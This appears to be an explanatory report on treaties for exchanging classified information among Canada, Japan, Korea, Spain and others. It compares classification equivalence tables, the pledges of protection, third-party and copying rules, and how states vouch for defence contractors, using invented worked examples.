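Only 18 officials, from two agencies, received notice in 2025 that they were eligible to handle information in the new category, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan to Add Economic Security to Scope of Designated Secrets* (2025) reported that the Japanese government has also planned to let officials classify information critical to economic security as specially designated secrets. The most sensitive economic information could then get the protection that Japan matches to SECRET or TOP SECRET.

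These tables can also influence how a state classifies its own secrets. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in *外務省行政文書管理規則の改正について* (2015) that government departments should keep KIMITSU as an upper tier of GOKUHI. Without it, the ministry said, Japan would have no equivalent to foreign TOP SECRET, and allies might stop sending information at that level. Japan could also use KIMITSU to obtain TOP SECRET protection abroad for its own most sensitive documents. The tier still appears in the top row of the table with Canada.

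### The same label, different safeguards

An equivalence table shows that Korea will guard a Canadian SECRET file under its Grade II rules, but not how good those rules are. Two states can match their levels exactly and still use different locks, background checks and computer networks.

Britain and the United States, for example, have different rules for destroying a foreign SECRET document. Britain requires a cleared person to destroy it in front of a cleared witness. The baseline US directive for agencies requires a record of the destruction, but requires a witness only for TOP SECRET. Britain also uses the same background check for access to foreign CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET information, so moving a file between these levels may not change whom Britain considers sufficiently vetted to read it.

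Canada and Spain state in the preamble to their agreement that they "share equivalent security standards", but the table doesn't test whether they do. Officials can address a difference without changing the table, but only if they know about it. The Spanish and Korean agreements both let the two states add security requirements in writing, so Canada could ask for a witness whenever a partner destroys Canadian SECRET documents. Canada would still depend on what the partner promises to do at the matched level.

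### The cost of too much protection

If a table sets the level too low, people with weaker vetting may see the information, or it may end up on a network that foreign spies can enter. A leak can't be reversed, but the originating state can usually correct an excessive level with a letter. Rounding up therefore makes sense when two systems don't match, as Britain does with CONFIDENTIAL.

Rounding up has drawbacks, though. Suppose a Korean supplier needs a PROTECTED B list of Canadian engineers to arrange their work at its factory. It might need staff and premises that Korea has cleared for Grade II, even though Canada would require much less of a domestic supplier. The supplier could wait for the clearances or give up the work. Canada might also leave useful details off the list to avoid this. If people often see a high marking on routine personal records, they may take that marking less seriously.

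The contract clauses for the British and Canadian frigates avoid much of this by setting protections that suit the information. They probably work best for a large programme whose officials have time to write detailed instructions. If two states exchange small amounts of such information across many projects, a table that overprotects some of it may take less work.

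## What does a state promise when it receives another's secrets?

Under the equivalence table, a Canadian SECRET file counts as Grade II in Korea. A separate pledge sets how well Korea must guard it, and states write such pledges in one of two ways.

Under the own-information standard, the receiving state promises to protect the file as well as it protects its own files at the matching level. Under the originator's standard, it promises to protect the file about as well as the originating state does. The two pledges have much the same effect unless one state's security rules are much weaker than the other's.

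### The two pledges in treaty texts

Article 5(1)(a) of Canada's agreement with Korea sets an own-information standard, which requires the receiving state to guard a file at least as well as its own information at the matching classification level. Article 7(2) of Canada's agreement with Japan requires protection equal to what the receiving state gives its own information. Both agreements are in the Canada Treaty Series. Japan made a similar pledge to India in 2015, in the *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the Republic of India* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan).

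Japan and Korea adopted the originator's standard in their November 2016 agreement on military secrets. Article 6(b) of the *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the Republic of Korea* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) calls for "a degree of protection substantially equivalent to that afforded by the Originating Party".

| Agreement | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States–United Kingdom, 1961 | Originator's standard |
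| Japan–United States, 2007 | Originator's standard |
| Japan–India, 2015 | Own-information standard |
| Japan–Korea, 2016 | Originator's standard |
| Canada–Japan, in force 2026 | Own-information standard |
| Canada–Spain, in force 2026 | Own-information standard |
| Canada–Korea, in force 2026 | Own-information standard |

Japan and Korea have each signed both kinds, so national habit alone doesn't explain the choice. Both American agreements in the table use the originator's standard. Perhaps countries that want American secrets have less room to bargain, though two agreements are weak evidence for that.

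### A worked example

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let L be the level that the originating state gives a file, and M the level that the equivalence table matches to it in the receiving state. Write O(L) for the protection that the originating state gives its own files at level L, and R(M) for the protection that the receiving state gives its own files at level M. The receiving state then owes the file:

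- under the own-information standard, at least R(M)
- under the originator's standard, roughly O(L)

O(L) doesn't appear in the first line, so the originating state's rules don't affect what the receiving state owes. The two pledges require the same protection only if R(M) and O(L) are about equal.

Suppose a Korean office holds a Canadian SECRET file and a Japanese file marked GOKUHI. Korea's tables with the two countries match both files to Grade II. Suppose also that the three countries have the following rules, which are invented for this example:

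| Rule | Canada and Japan, for their own files | Korea, for Grade II files |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the files | Every month | Once a year |
| Opening the safe | Two people together | One person alone |
| Repeating background checks | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |

Korea puts both files in one safe and applies its Grade II rules, so each file gets R(M). That is all Article 5(1)(a) requires for the Canadian file. But Korea promised Japan something close to O(L), which is much more, so it has kept this promise to Canada and broken the one to Japan.

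If a clerk takes both files home in February, Korea may not notice until the next annual count. Canada and Japan can both complain about the theft. Japan can also complain that Korea counts its files only once a year, but Canada can't use Article 5(1)(a) to do so.

The own-information standard is more demanding when the receiving state has the stricter rules. Suppose Korea counted its own Grade II files every week but counted the Canadian file and the Japanese file only once a month, and Japan also counted its own files once a month. Korea would break its promise to Canada by treating a Canadian file worse than its own. Japan would have no grounds for complaint, because Korea would be counting the Japanese file as often as Japan counts its own.

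In practice, protection includes locks, vetting, inventories and computer networks, and a state may be strict about vetting but lax about networks. So officials have to judge whether two systems are equivalent overall.

In the first case, Canada could also argue that Korea must count its files more often, because Article 5(1)(f) requires the receiving state to use "every available means" to prevent loss or compromise, and Korea could easily do so. Read literally, however, this clause requires more than any state does for its own secrets, and it would leave Article 5(1)(a) with no purpose. More plausibly, it requires Korea to make a serious effort within its own system. Canada could ask for monthly counts as an additional security requirement under Article 5(2), but Korea would have to agree.

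### How firm is the originator's standard?

The Japan–Korea pledge is looser than the symbols suggest. Korea must take "appropriate measures" to protect the information, which is closer to promising effort than guaranteeing a result. The protection need only be "substantially" equivalent, so a count every six weeks would probably satisfy Japan's monthly rule. The pledge is also subject to Korean law.

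The United States and the Netherlands used firmer wording in an arrangement for defence contracts, Overheid.nl's *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations*, which called for protection "at least equivalent" to the sender's. But the arrangement created no rights or obligations under international law, and the two sides decided not to enforce it in any court.

A receiving state also can't meet the originator's standard without knowing the originator's rules. Article 3 of the Japan–Korea agreement therefore requires each state to give the other its laws on protecting military secrets when asked. The laws may not be enough, since ministries often put the details in internal directives. The receiving state's duty can also grow if the originator tightens its rules. If Japan started counting its files weekly, Korea might have to count Japanese files more often, even though it had no say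 in the change.

Japan and Korea repeat the pledge whenever one state's representative hands over a secret. The receiving state must give an assurance that the recipient has a clearance and an official need for the information, and that the state will take measures to provide substantially equivalent protection. An official in the receiving government therefore has to consider whether these conditions are met each time, although giving the assurance often may make it routine.

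### When a treaty assumes equal standards

Some agreements assume that R(M) and O(L) are about equal. The *Agreement between the Government of Canada and the Government of the Kingdom of Spain* (Canada Treaty Series, 2026) does so in its preamble. If the assumption is true, a Canadian file gets about the same protection in Spain under either pledge.

If the belief stated in the preamble is false, Article 5(1)(a) of the agreement still requires Spain to give Canada's files only the protection it gives its own. Canada could argue that the preamble shows what both governments expected, and that Spain should meet that expectation. Spain could reply that the preamble only states a belief, while the article sets out the duty in plain words. Spain's argument seems stronger.

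Canada's agreements with Korea and Japan don't state that the two governments have comparable security. Japan's agreements with Canada and Korea instead treat it as a goal that visits by security officials can help achieve. That seems more honest, because two governments can pursue comparable security without first declaring that they have it.

### Why accept the looser pledge?

The main argument for the own-information standard is that a state can realistically run only one security system. Korea trains its guards, buys its safes and approves its networks for three grades of military secret. If it owed the originator's standard to ten countries, a clerk might have to learn ten sets of rules and remember which applied to each file. A report that drew on Canadian and Japanese secrets would have to satisfy both countries' rules. Clerks would make mistakes, and a strict rule they often get wrong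 may protect a file less than a weaker one they know well.

Self-interest also helps to enforce the own-information standard. Korea has good reason to secure its Grade II storage, because neglecting it would expose Korea's own secrets along with Canada's.

The own-information standard works less well the more valuable the foreign secret is compared with the receiving state's own secrets. A country with no advanced missiles may have designed its security rules for routine military plans, and it may be right not to spend more on protecting them. If an ally then sends it the design of an advanced missile, the standard requires only the protection meant for those plans.

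Adopting foreign rules can also provoke opposition at home. After Japan signed its 2007 agreement with the United States, Japan Press Weekly, which covers left-leaning movements in Japan, objected in *Japan and U.S. sign agreement on military secrecy* (2007) that Japan would have to handle American military information as the Americans do. It also warned that the agreement would infringe the public's right to know. The first objection was overstated, because the pledge requires only substantially equivalent protection in accordance with Japanese law. Even so, critics have less to object to when a government promises to treat foreign secrets like its own.

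A receiving state can also try to meet the originator's standard through its own classification system. An older U.S. Army regulation, *AR 380-5 Chapter XI Foreign Government Information*, let classified foreign information keep its original marking or take a US one. The US level had to ensure protection equivalent to what the foreign government required. In the symbols above, officials chose M so that R(M) was about as strong as O(L). If a partner's rules for SECRET were stricter than the American ones, officials could mark the file TOP SECRET, and the clerk handling it would still need to know only the American rules. This approach fails if the partner's rules are stricter than the receiving state's rules for its highest level.

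The own-information standard seems a sensible default for states with similar security systems and secrets of similar value. The originator's standard is probably worth the extra work when a state receives something far more sensitive than anything it already holds.

### "Subject to national laws"

Japan's agreements with Canada, India, Korea and the United States contain a broader condition. Under Article 3 of the Canada–Japan agreement, the receiving state protects information under the treaty's terms only if those terms are consistent with its "national laws, regulations, and procedures". Canada's agreements with Korea and Spain have no such general condition, although many of their individual duties refer to national law.

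Some references to national law do little harm. A treaty that requires Japan to clear officials in accordance with Japanese law only identifies the vetting system Japan will use. The general condition is more serious because it can remove a duty altogether.

Suppose a Japanese court orders the government to give a Canadian file to a defendant's lawyers, and Japanese law leaves no way to refuse. A state normally can't use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. But Japan could argue that the treaty never required it to withhold the file, because withholding it would have been inconsistent with Japanese law. Canada would have lost control of the secret and might have no breach to complain about.

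The condition is fair because a government can't reliably promise to do something that its courts or legislature forbid, and it is better to warn the other state in the text. How much the condition weakens the promise depends on the receiving state's law, so the originating state needs to read that law before it shares anything. The 2007 agreement between Japan and the United States, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes this easier. An annex lists the main Japanese laws, and the United States notifies Japan of its own through diplomatic channels.

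Canada and Korea must tell each other about changes in their laws that could affect protection, but their agreement requires nothing more. Canada and Japan must do this too, and must discuss whether to amend their treaty. Until they decide, the receiving state goes on protecting the information under the treaty, but again only as far as its own law allows. Japan's agreement with India has the same rule.

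The 2007 agreement with the United States leaves out that second exception. If a new Japanese law weakened protection, the United States could argue that Japan must keep to the agreement until both governments agree otherwise. That argument might fail, because Japan could point to the general condition in Article 2.

None of these agreements sets a deadline for reporting a change or requires notice before the new law takes effect. Under the Canada–Japan agreement, the protection Japan owes depends on its laws, regulations and procedures, but Japan has to report only changes to its laws and regulations. A ministry could therefore weaken the protection of Canadian files by using an internal procedure to double the time between file counts, without having to tell Canada. Canada would have no complaint under Article 7(2) as long as Japan counted its own files just as rarely.

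### Permitted purpose and written limits

The originating state can't choose the receiving state's locks, but it controls several other matters, including what the receiving state may do with the information. Suppose Canada gives Korea a radar's performance figures so that Korean technicians can repair it. Under Article 5(1)(b), Korea may not use the figures to design a competing radar or work out how to jam the Canadian one, unless Canada first agrees in writing. Either use could harm Canada even if the figures never leaked. The rule is hard to police, though, because an engineer who has studied the figures can't forget them when the next project begins.

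Canada can also set written limits on use under Article 5(1)(c), and Korea must comply. Unlike the additional security requirements in Article 5(2), these limits don't need Korea's agreement. For example, Canada can't require better safes without Korea's agreement, but it can limit Korea's use of the file to one repair job at one base. That limit also reduces the number of places from which someone could steal the file.

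The Canada–Japan agreement gives the originating state wider powers, letting it limit access, disclosure and release as well as use. By setting careful limits on each file, the originating state can make up for some of the weaknesses in the receiving state's rules. The Japan–Korea agreement has a stronger general pledge but no clause on written limits. Japan could get part of the same effect by defining the purpose narrowly when it sends a file.

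A secret may also belong to a company. The Canada–Japan clause on private rights, such as patents, binds the receiving state only in accordance with its own law. The US–Dutch arrangement gave owners more control, because it did not authorize anyone to use or disclose information covered by intellectual property rights until the owner had given specific written permission.

### The third-party rule

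The third-party rule bans the receiving state from passing the information to anyone outside the two states without the originating state's written consent. If Korea gave Canadian missile data to a country that buys Korean missiles, the buyer would have made no promise to Canada to protect the data, and Canada might not know that the buyer had it.

The rule can be inconvenient among allies. During an exercise with American forces, a Korean officer needs Canada's consent to give them a Canadian secret, even if Canada would be willing to share it with the United States. The Canada–Korea agreement makes no exception for emergencies, so officials need to consider likely recipients in advance.

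The definition of a third party also varies. The Canada–Korea agreement covers third countries and the people and legal entities from them. It is unclear whether this includes international organisations, since they don't obviously come "from" any country. The Canada–Japan agreement explicitly includes them. If Korea wanted to give a Canadian file to an international organisation, Canada could still object that this was outside the permitted purpose.

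### Cleared people and companies

Article 15(3) of the Canada–Korea agreement narrows the third-party rule. A person with a personnel security clearance from either state is not a third party, and neither is a contractor with a facility security clearance from either state.

Suppose an Australian engineer works at a missile plant in Korea and holds a Korean clearance. Because Korea has cleared her, Article 15(3) lets it show her a Canadian drawing without Canada's written consent. The third-party rule would otherwise require that consent, since she is from a third country. She must still have a need-to-know, a clearance at the right level and a security briefing. She may not pass the drawing to the Australian government, which remains a third party.

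Many defence companies employ foreigners, and the work would slow down if each foreign employee needed a letter from another government. The clause also fits the rest of the treaty, under which Canada already relies on Korea to vet Korean citizens. Korea presumably applies the same law when it vets an Australian.

But relying on that vetting is riskier with foreigners. Korea may find it harder to check their earlier lives abroad, and it may trust a country that Canada does not. Canada has no right under Article 15(3) to learn the engineer's nationality or to object to it.

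Companies raise a similar problem because a facility security clearance covers a particular site, but the exemption in Article 15(3) applies to the contractor that holds it. A foreign company with one cleared plant in Korea might argue that it could send Canadian drawings to its head office abroad. Other articles should prevent this, since they require clearances for the contractor's facility before the company receives the drawings and for the people who see them. The exemption also doesn't cover a head office that belongs to a separate parent company, unless Canada or Korea has cleared the parent too.

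Other texts are stricter:

| Text | May the receiving state show the secret to a cleared engineer from a third country without asking? |
|---|---|
| Canada–Korea and Canada–Spain | Yes, if the engineer meets the usual conditions for access |
| Canada–Japan | Yes, if the engineer has a need-to-know and has access under the article on contractors |
| US–Dutch arrangement | No, if the information is CONFIDENTIAL or above |

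The Canada–Japan exemption covers only individuals, so a foreign company is still a third party even if it has a cleared site. The US–Dutch rule applied to any person "holding the citizenship of any third country". Read literally, that included a Dutch citizen with a second passport. The rule gave the sender more control, but it could have kept a company from using some of its own cleared staff until the other government replied.

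Canada could try to get similar control over Korea's use of a file by stating that only Canadian and Korean citizens may work with it. Korea might object that this limits access, while Article 5(1)(c) mentions only limits on use. The Canada–Japan agreement avoids that dispute by mentioning limits on both access and use.

### Copying, sending and destroying

Each copy is another thing to guard, so the treaties regulate copying as well as storage. They differ in how much the receiving state may do without asking:

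| Step | Canada–Korea | Canada–Japan | Japan–Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Only with the originating state's written consent | As many copies as official work requires | As many copies as official work requires |
| Translating | Only with the originating state's written consent | By cleared people with a need-to-know | By cleared people |
| Sending between the two states | By approved courier or other means that both sides approve | Through government channels | Through government channels |
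| When the receiving state no longer needs the information | It destroys or returns the information, once the originating state authorises this | It destroys the information | It returns or destroys the information |
| When the originating state wants the information back | It may request return or destruction at any time | No clause | No clause |

The Canada–Korea rule gives Canada the most control, but it could slow daily work. If Korean technicians needed a Canadian manual in Korean, they would have to wait for written consent before anyone translated it. Canadian officials can avoid the delay by giving consent when they send the manual. Canada and Spain require consent only for information at CONFIDENTIAL or above, so Spanish officials can copy a PROTECTED A list of names without Canada's consent.

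Copying is harder to define for electronic files. A computer may automatically back up a file every night, and the Canada–Korea agreement doesn't specify whether each backup is a reproduction that needs consent. The two governments would be wise to settle this before sending the file.

The rules for sending information are much more detailed. Canada and Japan put documents in two sealed or tamper-indicating layers. The inner envelope shows the classification level, and the outer one gives no indication of it. The final recipient signs a receipt, which goes back to the sender. The originating state remains responsible for the document until the receiving state has it.

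If a consignment is too large for a courier, Canada and Korea draw up a transport plan, which may cover the vehicle, the route and the escort. They can also allow electronic transmission, but must first agree on the security procedures. Canada and Japan require encryption suited to the classification level. Each state approves the security of its own computer systems, so the originating state again has to trust the receiving state's judgement.

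The right to recall information is useful if the originating state loses confidence in the receiving state. Canada can tell Korea to return or destroy a file even if Korea still needs it. Japan has to destroy a file only once it no longer needs the file for the agreed purpose, and Japan will usually know this before Canada does. Canada could perhaps set an end date in advance through a written limit.

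When a Korean contractor finishes its work, Korea must make sure that the information goes back to Canada, unless Canada gives written instructions to destroy it. Returning a paper file or a piece of equipment gives Canada some evidence that the contractor no longer has it. Returning an electronic file is much weaker evidence, because the contractor can keep a copy.

The agreement between Japan and Korea requires them to destroy documents by burning, shredding, pulping or another method that prevents reconstruction. Under the agreement between Canada and Korea, the receiving state destroys documents as it would its own information at the matching level, so the own-information standard covers destruction as well as storage. That agreement doesn't require Korea to send Canada a certificate of destruction, although Canada could ask for one.

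### After the treaty ends

Either state can leave any of these treaties fairly quickly. Canada's agreement with Spain ends three months after notice, and its agreement with Korea ends after six. Japan's agreements with Canada and Korea run for a year at a time and renew automatically unless one state gives 90 days' notice.

The duty to protect information already received has no end date. In Canada's agreements with Korea and Spain, the originating state can release the other from this duty. The final article of the Canada–Japan agreement has no such provision, but Canada could presumably declassify the information or agree in writing to its publication. Japan and Korea must keep protecting each other's secrets during a dispute about their agreement, so neither can use the secrets to pressure the other.

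The duty that survives termination has the same strengths and weaknesses as the original pledge. Suppose Canada and Korea ended their agreement, and Korea later relaxed its Grade II rules. Canadian files would still be entitled to the same protection as Korean ones, but that protection would be weaker than before. Korea would probably still have to report a change in its law, since the files remain protected "according to the provisions" of the treaty. It is less clear whether the two states would have to keep their security authorities to receive such reports.

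The 2026 agreement between Canada and Korea has no clause on secrets exchanged under the 1999 agreement that it replaced. Its survival clause covers only information that the states provide under the new agreement. The protection of older files may therefore depend on the terms of the 1999 agreement, so officials may need to keep a copy of it for as long as they keep the files.

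## How does the receiving state vouch for its own contractors?

A Korean ministry that receives Canadian drawings can lock them in its own safe. But if a Korean company has to build something from them, the drawings go to a private factory that isn't a party to any treaty and whose staff Canada doesn't know. Under its agreement with Korea in the Canada Treaty Series, Canada asks the Korean government about the company and relies on the answer rather than judging the company itself.

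The receiving state vouches for its contractors with a security assurance, a written statement from its authority to the other state's that a person or contractor holds a valid clearance. Canada can then assess once, for a whole industry, how well the Korean government judges Korean companies, instead of assessing each company itself.

### A worked contract

Suppose Northlake, a Canadian company that makes naval radars, wants a Korean company called Saebom to machine the radar's housing at its plant in Changwon. (Both companies are invented.) The drawings are SECRET, so Korea must guard them as Grade II. Articles 9 to 12 divide the duties between the two states:

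| Stage | Duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the award | Withhold the contract and the drawings until the other state's authority confirms that the company meets the security requirements | Canada |
| Request for an assurance | Respond within five working days | Korea |
| If Saebom has no suitable clearance | Assess the company and decide whether to clear it | Korea |
| During that assessment | Help, if the other authority asks | Canada |
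| Writing the contract | Make sure it contains the security clauses | Both |
| Writing the contract | Send the other authority a copy of the security requirements | Canada |
| Before Saebom gets the drawings | Check the plant and the people who will see them | Korea |
| During the work | Inspect the plant periodically | Korea |
| If Saebom loses its clearance | Tell the other authority promptly | Korea |

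Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contract Security Manual* (2020) requires Canadian contractors such as Northlake to get written approval before awarding a subcontract abroad, and officials must verify the foreign company's security status first. They can't clear Saebom themselves because, as Mondaq's *It was just a simple corporate restructure* explains, the Canadian programme clears only Canadian companies and their personnel in Canada. Canada couldn't clear the plant in Changwon even if Northlake owned it.

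The Canadian directorate therefore writes to the Korean one. The treaty prescribes no form for the request. The Multinational Industrial Security Working Group's (1989) model security instruction for multinational defence projects gives an idea of what a good request contains: the highest classification level involved, the nature and volume of the information, and the reason the company needs it. Volume matters because a company that can guard one folder may have nowhere secure to store a truckload of equipment.

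Korea has five working days to respond, but the treaty sets no deadline for completing an assessment. If Saebom already holds a clearance, the authority can confirm it. If not, the authority must assess the company. A reply on the fourth day that an assessment has begun would satisfy the treaty, and Northlake might then wait months for the result.

The duty to assess still helps companies that are new to classified work. Saebom may never have needed a clearance before, and the Canadian request is enough to start the process. Korea can still refuse. It can also ask Canada for help, which would be useful if, say, one of Saebom's directors had spent ten years in Vancouver.

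The contract comes next. Unlike the treaty, its security clauses bind Saebom directly. It must also describe the security requirements and list the classified information that Saebom will receive or produce, with the level of each item. Canada sends a copy of this description to the Korean authority, so the inspectors know what should be in the plant. Article 11 covers work done outside the contractor's home country. If Saebom's engineers did the machining in Ottawa, Canada would have to make sure that the description reached Korea.

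One of the required clauses sets out how a state inspects contractors in its own territory. It therefore lets the Korean authority inspect the Changwon plant but gives Canada no right to do so.

A contract can set a higher standard than the treaty does. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International security issues*, part of a manual that Canada has since replaced, required foreign contractors to give Canadian information protection equivalent to Canada's own. If Saebom signed such a clause, it would owe Canada the originator's standard, while Korea itself owes only the own-information standard. But Korean inspectors would presumably judge the plant by Korean rules, so they might not notice if Saebom fell short of the Canadian ones.

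Before Saebom gets the drawings, Korea must make sure that the plant is cleared and that everyone who will see the drawings meets the usual conditions for access. The plant also needs a security officer cleared to the right level.

If Saebom wants a smaller Korean firm to coat the housing, that firm must meet the same conditions, because the treaty counts a subcontract as a classified contract. Canada is supposed to prevent the award until Korea has confirmed the firm's security, but it may not know about the subcontract unless Northlake's contract requires Saebom to report it. Canada's own rules avoid this problem for contracts run from Canada, because a contractor there needs the government's approval for each level of subcontracting.

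### When a clearance lapses

Eight months into the work, a Korean inspector finds that Northlake's drawings were left on a bench overnight, and the Korean authority suspends Saebom's clearance. Korea must tell Canada promptly, but the treaty doesn't require it to give a reason, so Canada might not learn whether Saebom forgot some paperwork or employed a spy. If the inspector thinks someone may have seen the drawings, Korea must separately report a possible compromise.

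The treaty doesn't specify what happens to the contract either. Canada should probably stop sending drawings, since it may provide them only to a company that Korea has confirmed. It can also ask Korea to return the ones already in Changwon.

National rules often let a suspended contractor keep working. In Canada, a suspended company has 30 days to explain how it will fix the problem. Meanwhile, it may be able to continue its existing contracts if the contracting officials and the department they buy for agree. The security programme that suspended it doesn't make that decision. The US Code of Federal Regulations has a similar rule in *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. A company whose clearance the government has invalidated can't bid for new classified contracts, but may continue existing ones if the contracting agency agrees.

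These rules seem reasonable for minor faults, because halting a ship repair over a broken lock could do more harm than the fault itself. They also let a company keep holding secrets after its own government has found its security inadequate. An ally that hears of a suspension should ask whether the company has stopped work.

### What the assurance contains

The French defence ministry's *Facility Security Clearance Information Sheet (FSCIS)* (2022) is a form that one authority uses to ask another about a company. DCSA uses a form of the same name for American companies' queries about foreign ones. In the reply section, the replying authority ticks boxes to confirm that the site holds a clearance, can store classified material and has approved computer systems, with a level for each. It also enters the date the assurance expires and has space for remarks.

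The form has no box for the date or findings of the last inspection, and none for thefts, lost documents, faults that the company has yet to fix, or who owns the company. An official could put any of this under "remarks", but the form doesn't require it. Two plants can therefore receive identical assurances even if one passed its inspection easily and the other only narrowly.

For computer networks, the form gives a yes or no on approval, and a level. The instructions for an earlier version, in the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group's *Facility Security Clearance Information Sheet (FIS)* (1991), call a simple yes or no about computer systems "insufficient". They warn that the details will often be classified, and advise the requesting authority to contact its counterpart separately. The current form shows whether someone has approved the network, but not which threats the approval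 considered or how long ago it was given.

An assurance under the Canada–Korea agreement can be even shorter, since it need only indicate whether the contractor has a valid clearance. The UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021) describes a parallel form for individuals, which foreign authorities can use to ask the British national security authority whether a person holds a clearance.

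A company's clearance may also permit less than the word suggests. In Canada's domestic system, a company with a facility security clearance needs separate approval to store classified information on its premises. Officials give that approval only after a contract is awarded, and only for that contract and site. The company then needs further approval to put the information on its computers. The United States also separates a company's eligibility for access from its ability to safeguard what it receives.

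Suppose Korea asks Canada about Northlake before awarding it a contract. If Canada correctly replies that Northlake holds a SECRET clearance, Korea could wrongly conclude that Northlake's site is ready to receive Korean files. Korea should also ask about storage and computers, and ask again after the award, once Canadian officials have inspected the site.

The expiry date guards against relying on an old assurance. The 1991 instructions make the date compulsory and leave it to the requesting authority to apply for a renewal. The authority that gave the assurance promises to report if the clearance is lost before that date. In Canada a facility security clearance lasts for up to a year, after which officials renew it if the company still has classified work or is bidding for some.

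### What a facility clearance examines

Much of the examination concerns the people who run the company. In Canada, the government screens the company's key senior officials and may also screen every owner, director and partner with influence over it. The company must appoint a security officer who is an employee, lives in Canada and is normally a Canadian citizen. It also signs a security agreement that sets out how it could lose its clearance.

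The American criteria are similar. The company must exist under US law, operate in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. It must have a real need for classified information. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and its insider threat official, who is in charge of detecting employees who might leak or steal, must each qualify for a clearance.

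If the company will store secrets, inspectors also look at the building. The Canadian manual describes a series of zones, from public to high-security, with tighter control at each step. It notes that an intruder with enough time can defeat almost any physical barrier, so companies have to plan around how long guards or police would take to arrive, and a strong door in a remote plant might protect less than a weaker one near a police station.

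### Foreign owners

Officials also check whether the company is under foreign control or influence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a US company is if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work, even if that power has never been used. Officials consider the size of the foreign stake, whether a foreign government holds part of it, how sensitive the information is, and any security agreements with the owner's country.

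A company in this position can't get a clearance until it reduces the risk. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has:

| Foreign owner's position | Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a board member, and no right to a seat | Board resolution | The company certifies that it will keep the owner away from classified information |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
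| Control of the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice on the board but can't hold a majority |
| Control of the company | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens take over the votes attached to the owner's shares |

Canada also tries to reduce the risk case by case, but it won't clear any company with an owner from a country that is outside NATO and has no security instrument with Canada.

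An ally sees none of this in an assurance. The treaty sets no common test of ownership, so if a foreign fund owned 30% of Saebom, Korean officials would decide under Korean law whether that mattered, even if Canada trusted the fund's home country much less than Korea does.

Ownership can also change while an assurance is in force. When a foreign buyer takes over a cleared American company, officials may keep its clearance valid while they negotiate a remedy, provided that nothing indicates a danger to classified information. An ally could therefore hold an accurate assurance about a company while knowing nothing about its new owner. The standard form provides for notice of changes to the details listed on it, but the owner isn't one of them. For a valuable secret, the originating state would do well to ask about ownership directly, and to ask again during the contract.

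### The Japanese version

Article 17 of Canada's agreement with Japan in the Canada Treaty Series also leaves contractors to the receiving state. It says more about what happens at the site and less about what one government tells the other:

| Matter | Canada–Korea, Articles 9 to 12 | Canada–Japan, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Includes contracts between companies in the two countries | Contracts with the receiving government, and their subcontracts |
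| Test for the site | A valid facility security clearance | The capability to protect information at the relevant level |
| Inspections | Periodic | Initial and periodic |
| Register of cleared people at each site | No clause | Required |
| Person responsible at each site | A security officer with a clearance | Someone with "responsibility and authority" for protection |
| Information the contractor produces from the secrets | Listed in the contract with its level | Marked, and protected comparably to the original |
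| Written assurance about a company | On request | No clause |
| Notice of a suspended clearance | Prompt | No clause |

The register would be valuable after a leak, because investigators could start with a list of the people authorized to see the secrets instead of relying on the company to remember who they were. Routine inspectors can also check that each person on the list has a matching clearance and a current job. The agreement doesn't give Canada a right to see the register.

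The difference in the first row of the table matters most in practice. The Japanese agreement defines a contractor as someone who performs a contract with the receiving state, so Article 17 doesn't clearly cover a direct contract between Northlake and a Japanese machine shop. Canada could instead pass the drawings to the Japanese government, which could then release them to a company working for it. Canada and Japan may have dealt with direct contracts, assurances and suspensions in more detailed arrangements under the treaty. On the treaty text alone, the Korean agreement is better suited to trade between companies.

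Japan's duties under Article 17 are also weaker than Korea's. Japan must take "appropriate measures", subject to its own law, to ensure the inspections and other conditions, while Korea "shall ensure" that its contractors meet the conditions. Neither agreement defines "periodic", so a state that inspected a plant every five years could argue that it had complied.

Canada's manual doesn't publish a fixed interval either. How often inspectors visit a Canadian company depends on its contracts, their classification levels and its record of compliance. The company must accept both scheduled and unscheduled visits as a normal condition of the work. Unscheduled visits are probably more useful than frequent ones, since a company that knows the date can fix lapses just before the inspectors arrive.

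### Why leave it to the home state?

The home state has powers that a foreign government would find hard to get. If Saebom refuses to open a cabinet, the Korean authority can withdraw its clearance, and Korean police and courts can act if someone has broken the law. A Canadian inspector could only leave and complain. In Canada, a company can lose its clearance for refusing entry to an inspector. When the department revokes a clearance, it recommends that government buyers end all of the company's existing contracts, and the company's staff lose their security screenings.

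Vetting people also depends on local knowledge. In Germany, according to a document from Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies, an applicant names five people to the authorities, who verify the applicant's identity with two of them and interview three as referees. They may also question others. Canadian officials would struggle to do this in Changwon, because they would need fluent Korean, access to Korean criminal records and some sense of which answers were odd.

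The home state can also monitor a contractor after the contract begins. When an American company wins a classified contract from a foreign customer, it must notify the US agency responsible for the company's security. Under the regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, the agency then oversees the contract's security requirements "on behalf of the foreign government". The foreign customer gets inspectors who already know the company and visit it for other reasons.

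Relying on the receiving state's assurance also avoids duplicate inspections. A successful supplier might hold secrets from ten allied states. If each insisted on its own inspections, the supplier would spend much of the year hosting them, and ten foreign governments would know where its security was weak.

### Reasons to doubt the word of an ally

The home state has the power to enforce security at its contractors but less incentive to use it. If Korea refuses to clear Saebom, it loses the jobs and the export order, but if it clears Saebom and the drawings leak, Canada bears most of the damage. Even an honest official might be a little more patient with a company that keeps promising to replace its locks. The risk is greatest with a company like Saebom, whose only classified customer is foreign, because its poor locks endanger no Korean secrets.

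A second difficulty is that states check different things. According to the Luxembourg document, officials can read an applicant's tax returns in some states but not in others. Those returns could reveal debts or unexplained income. Two engineers can therefore hold matching clearances after quite different investigations, and the assurance for each would look the same.

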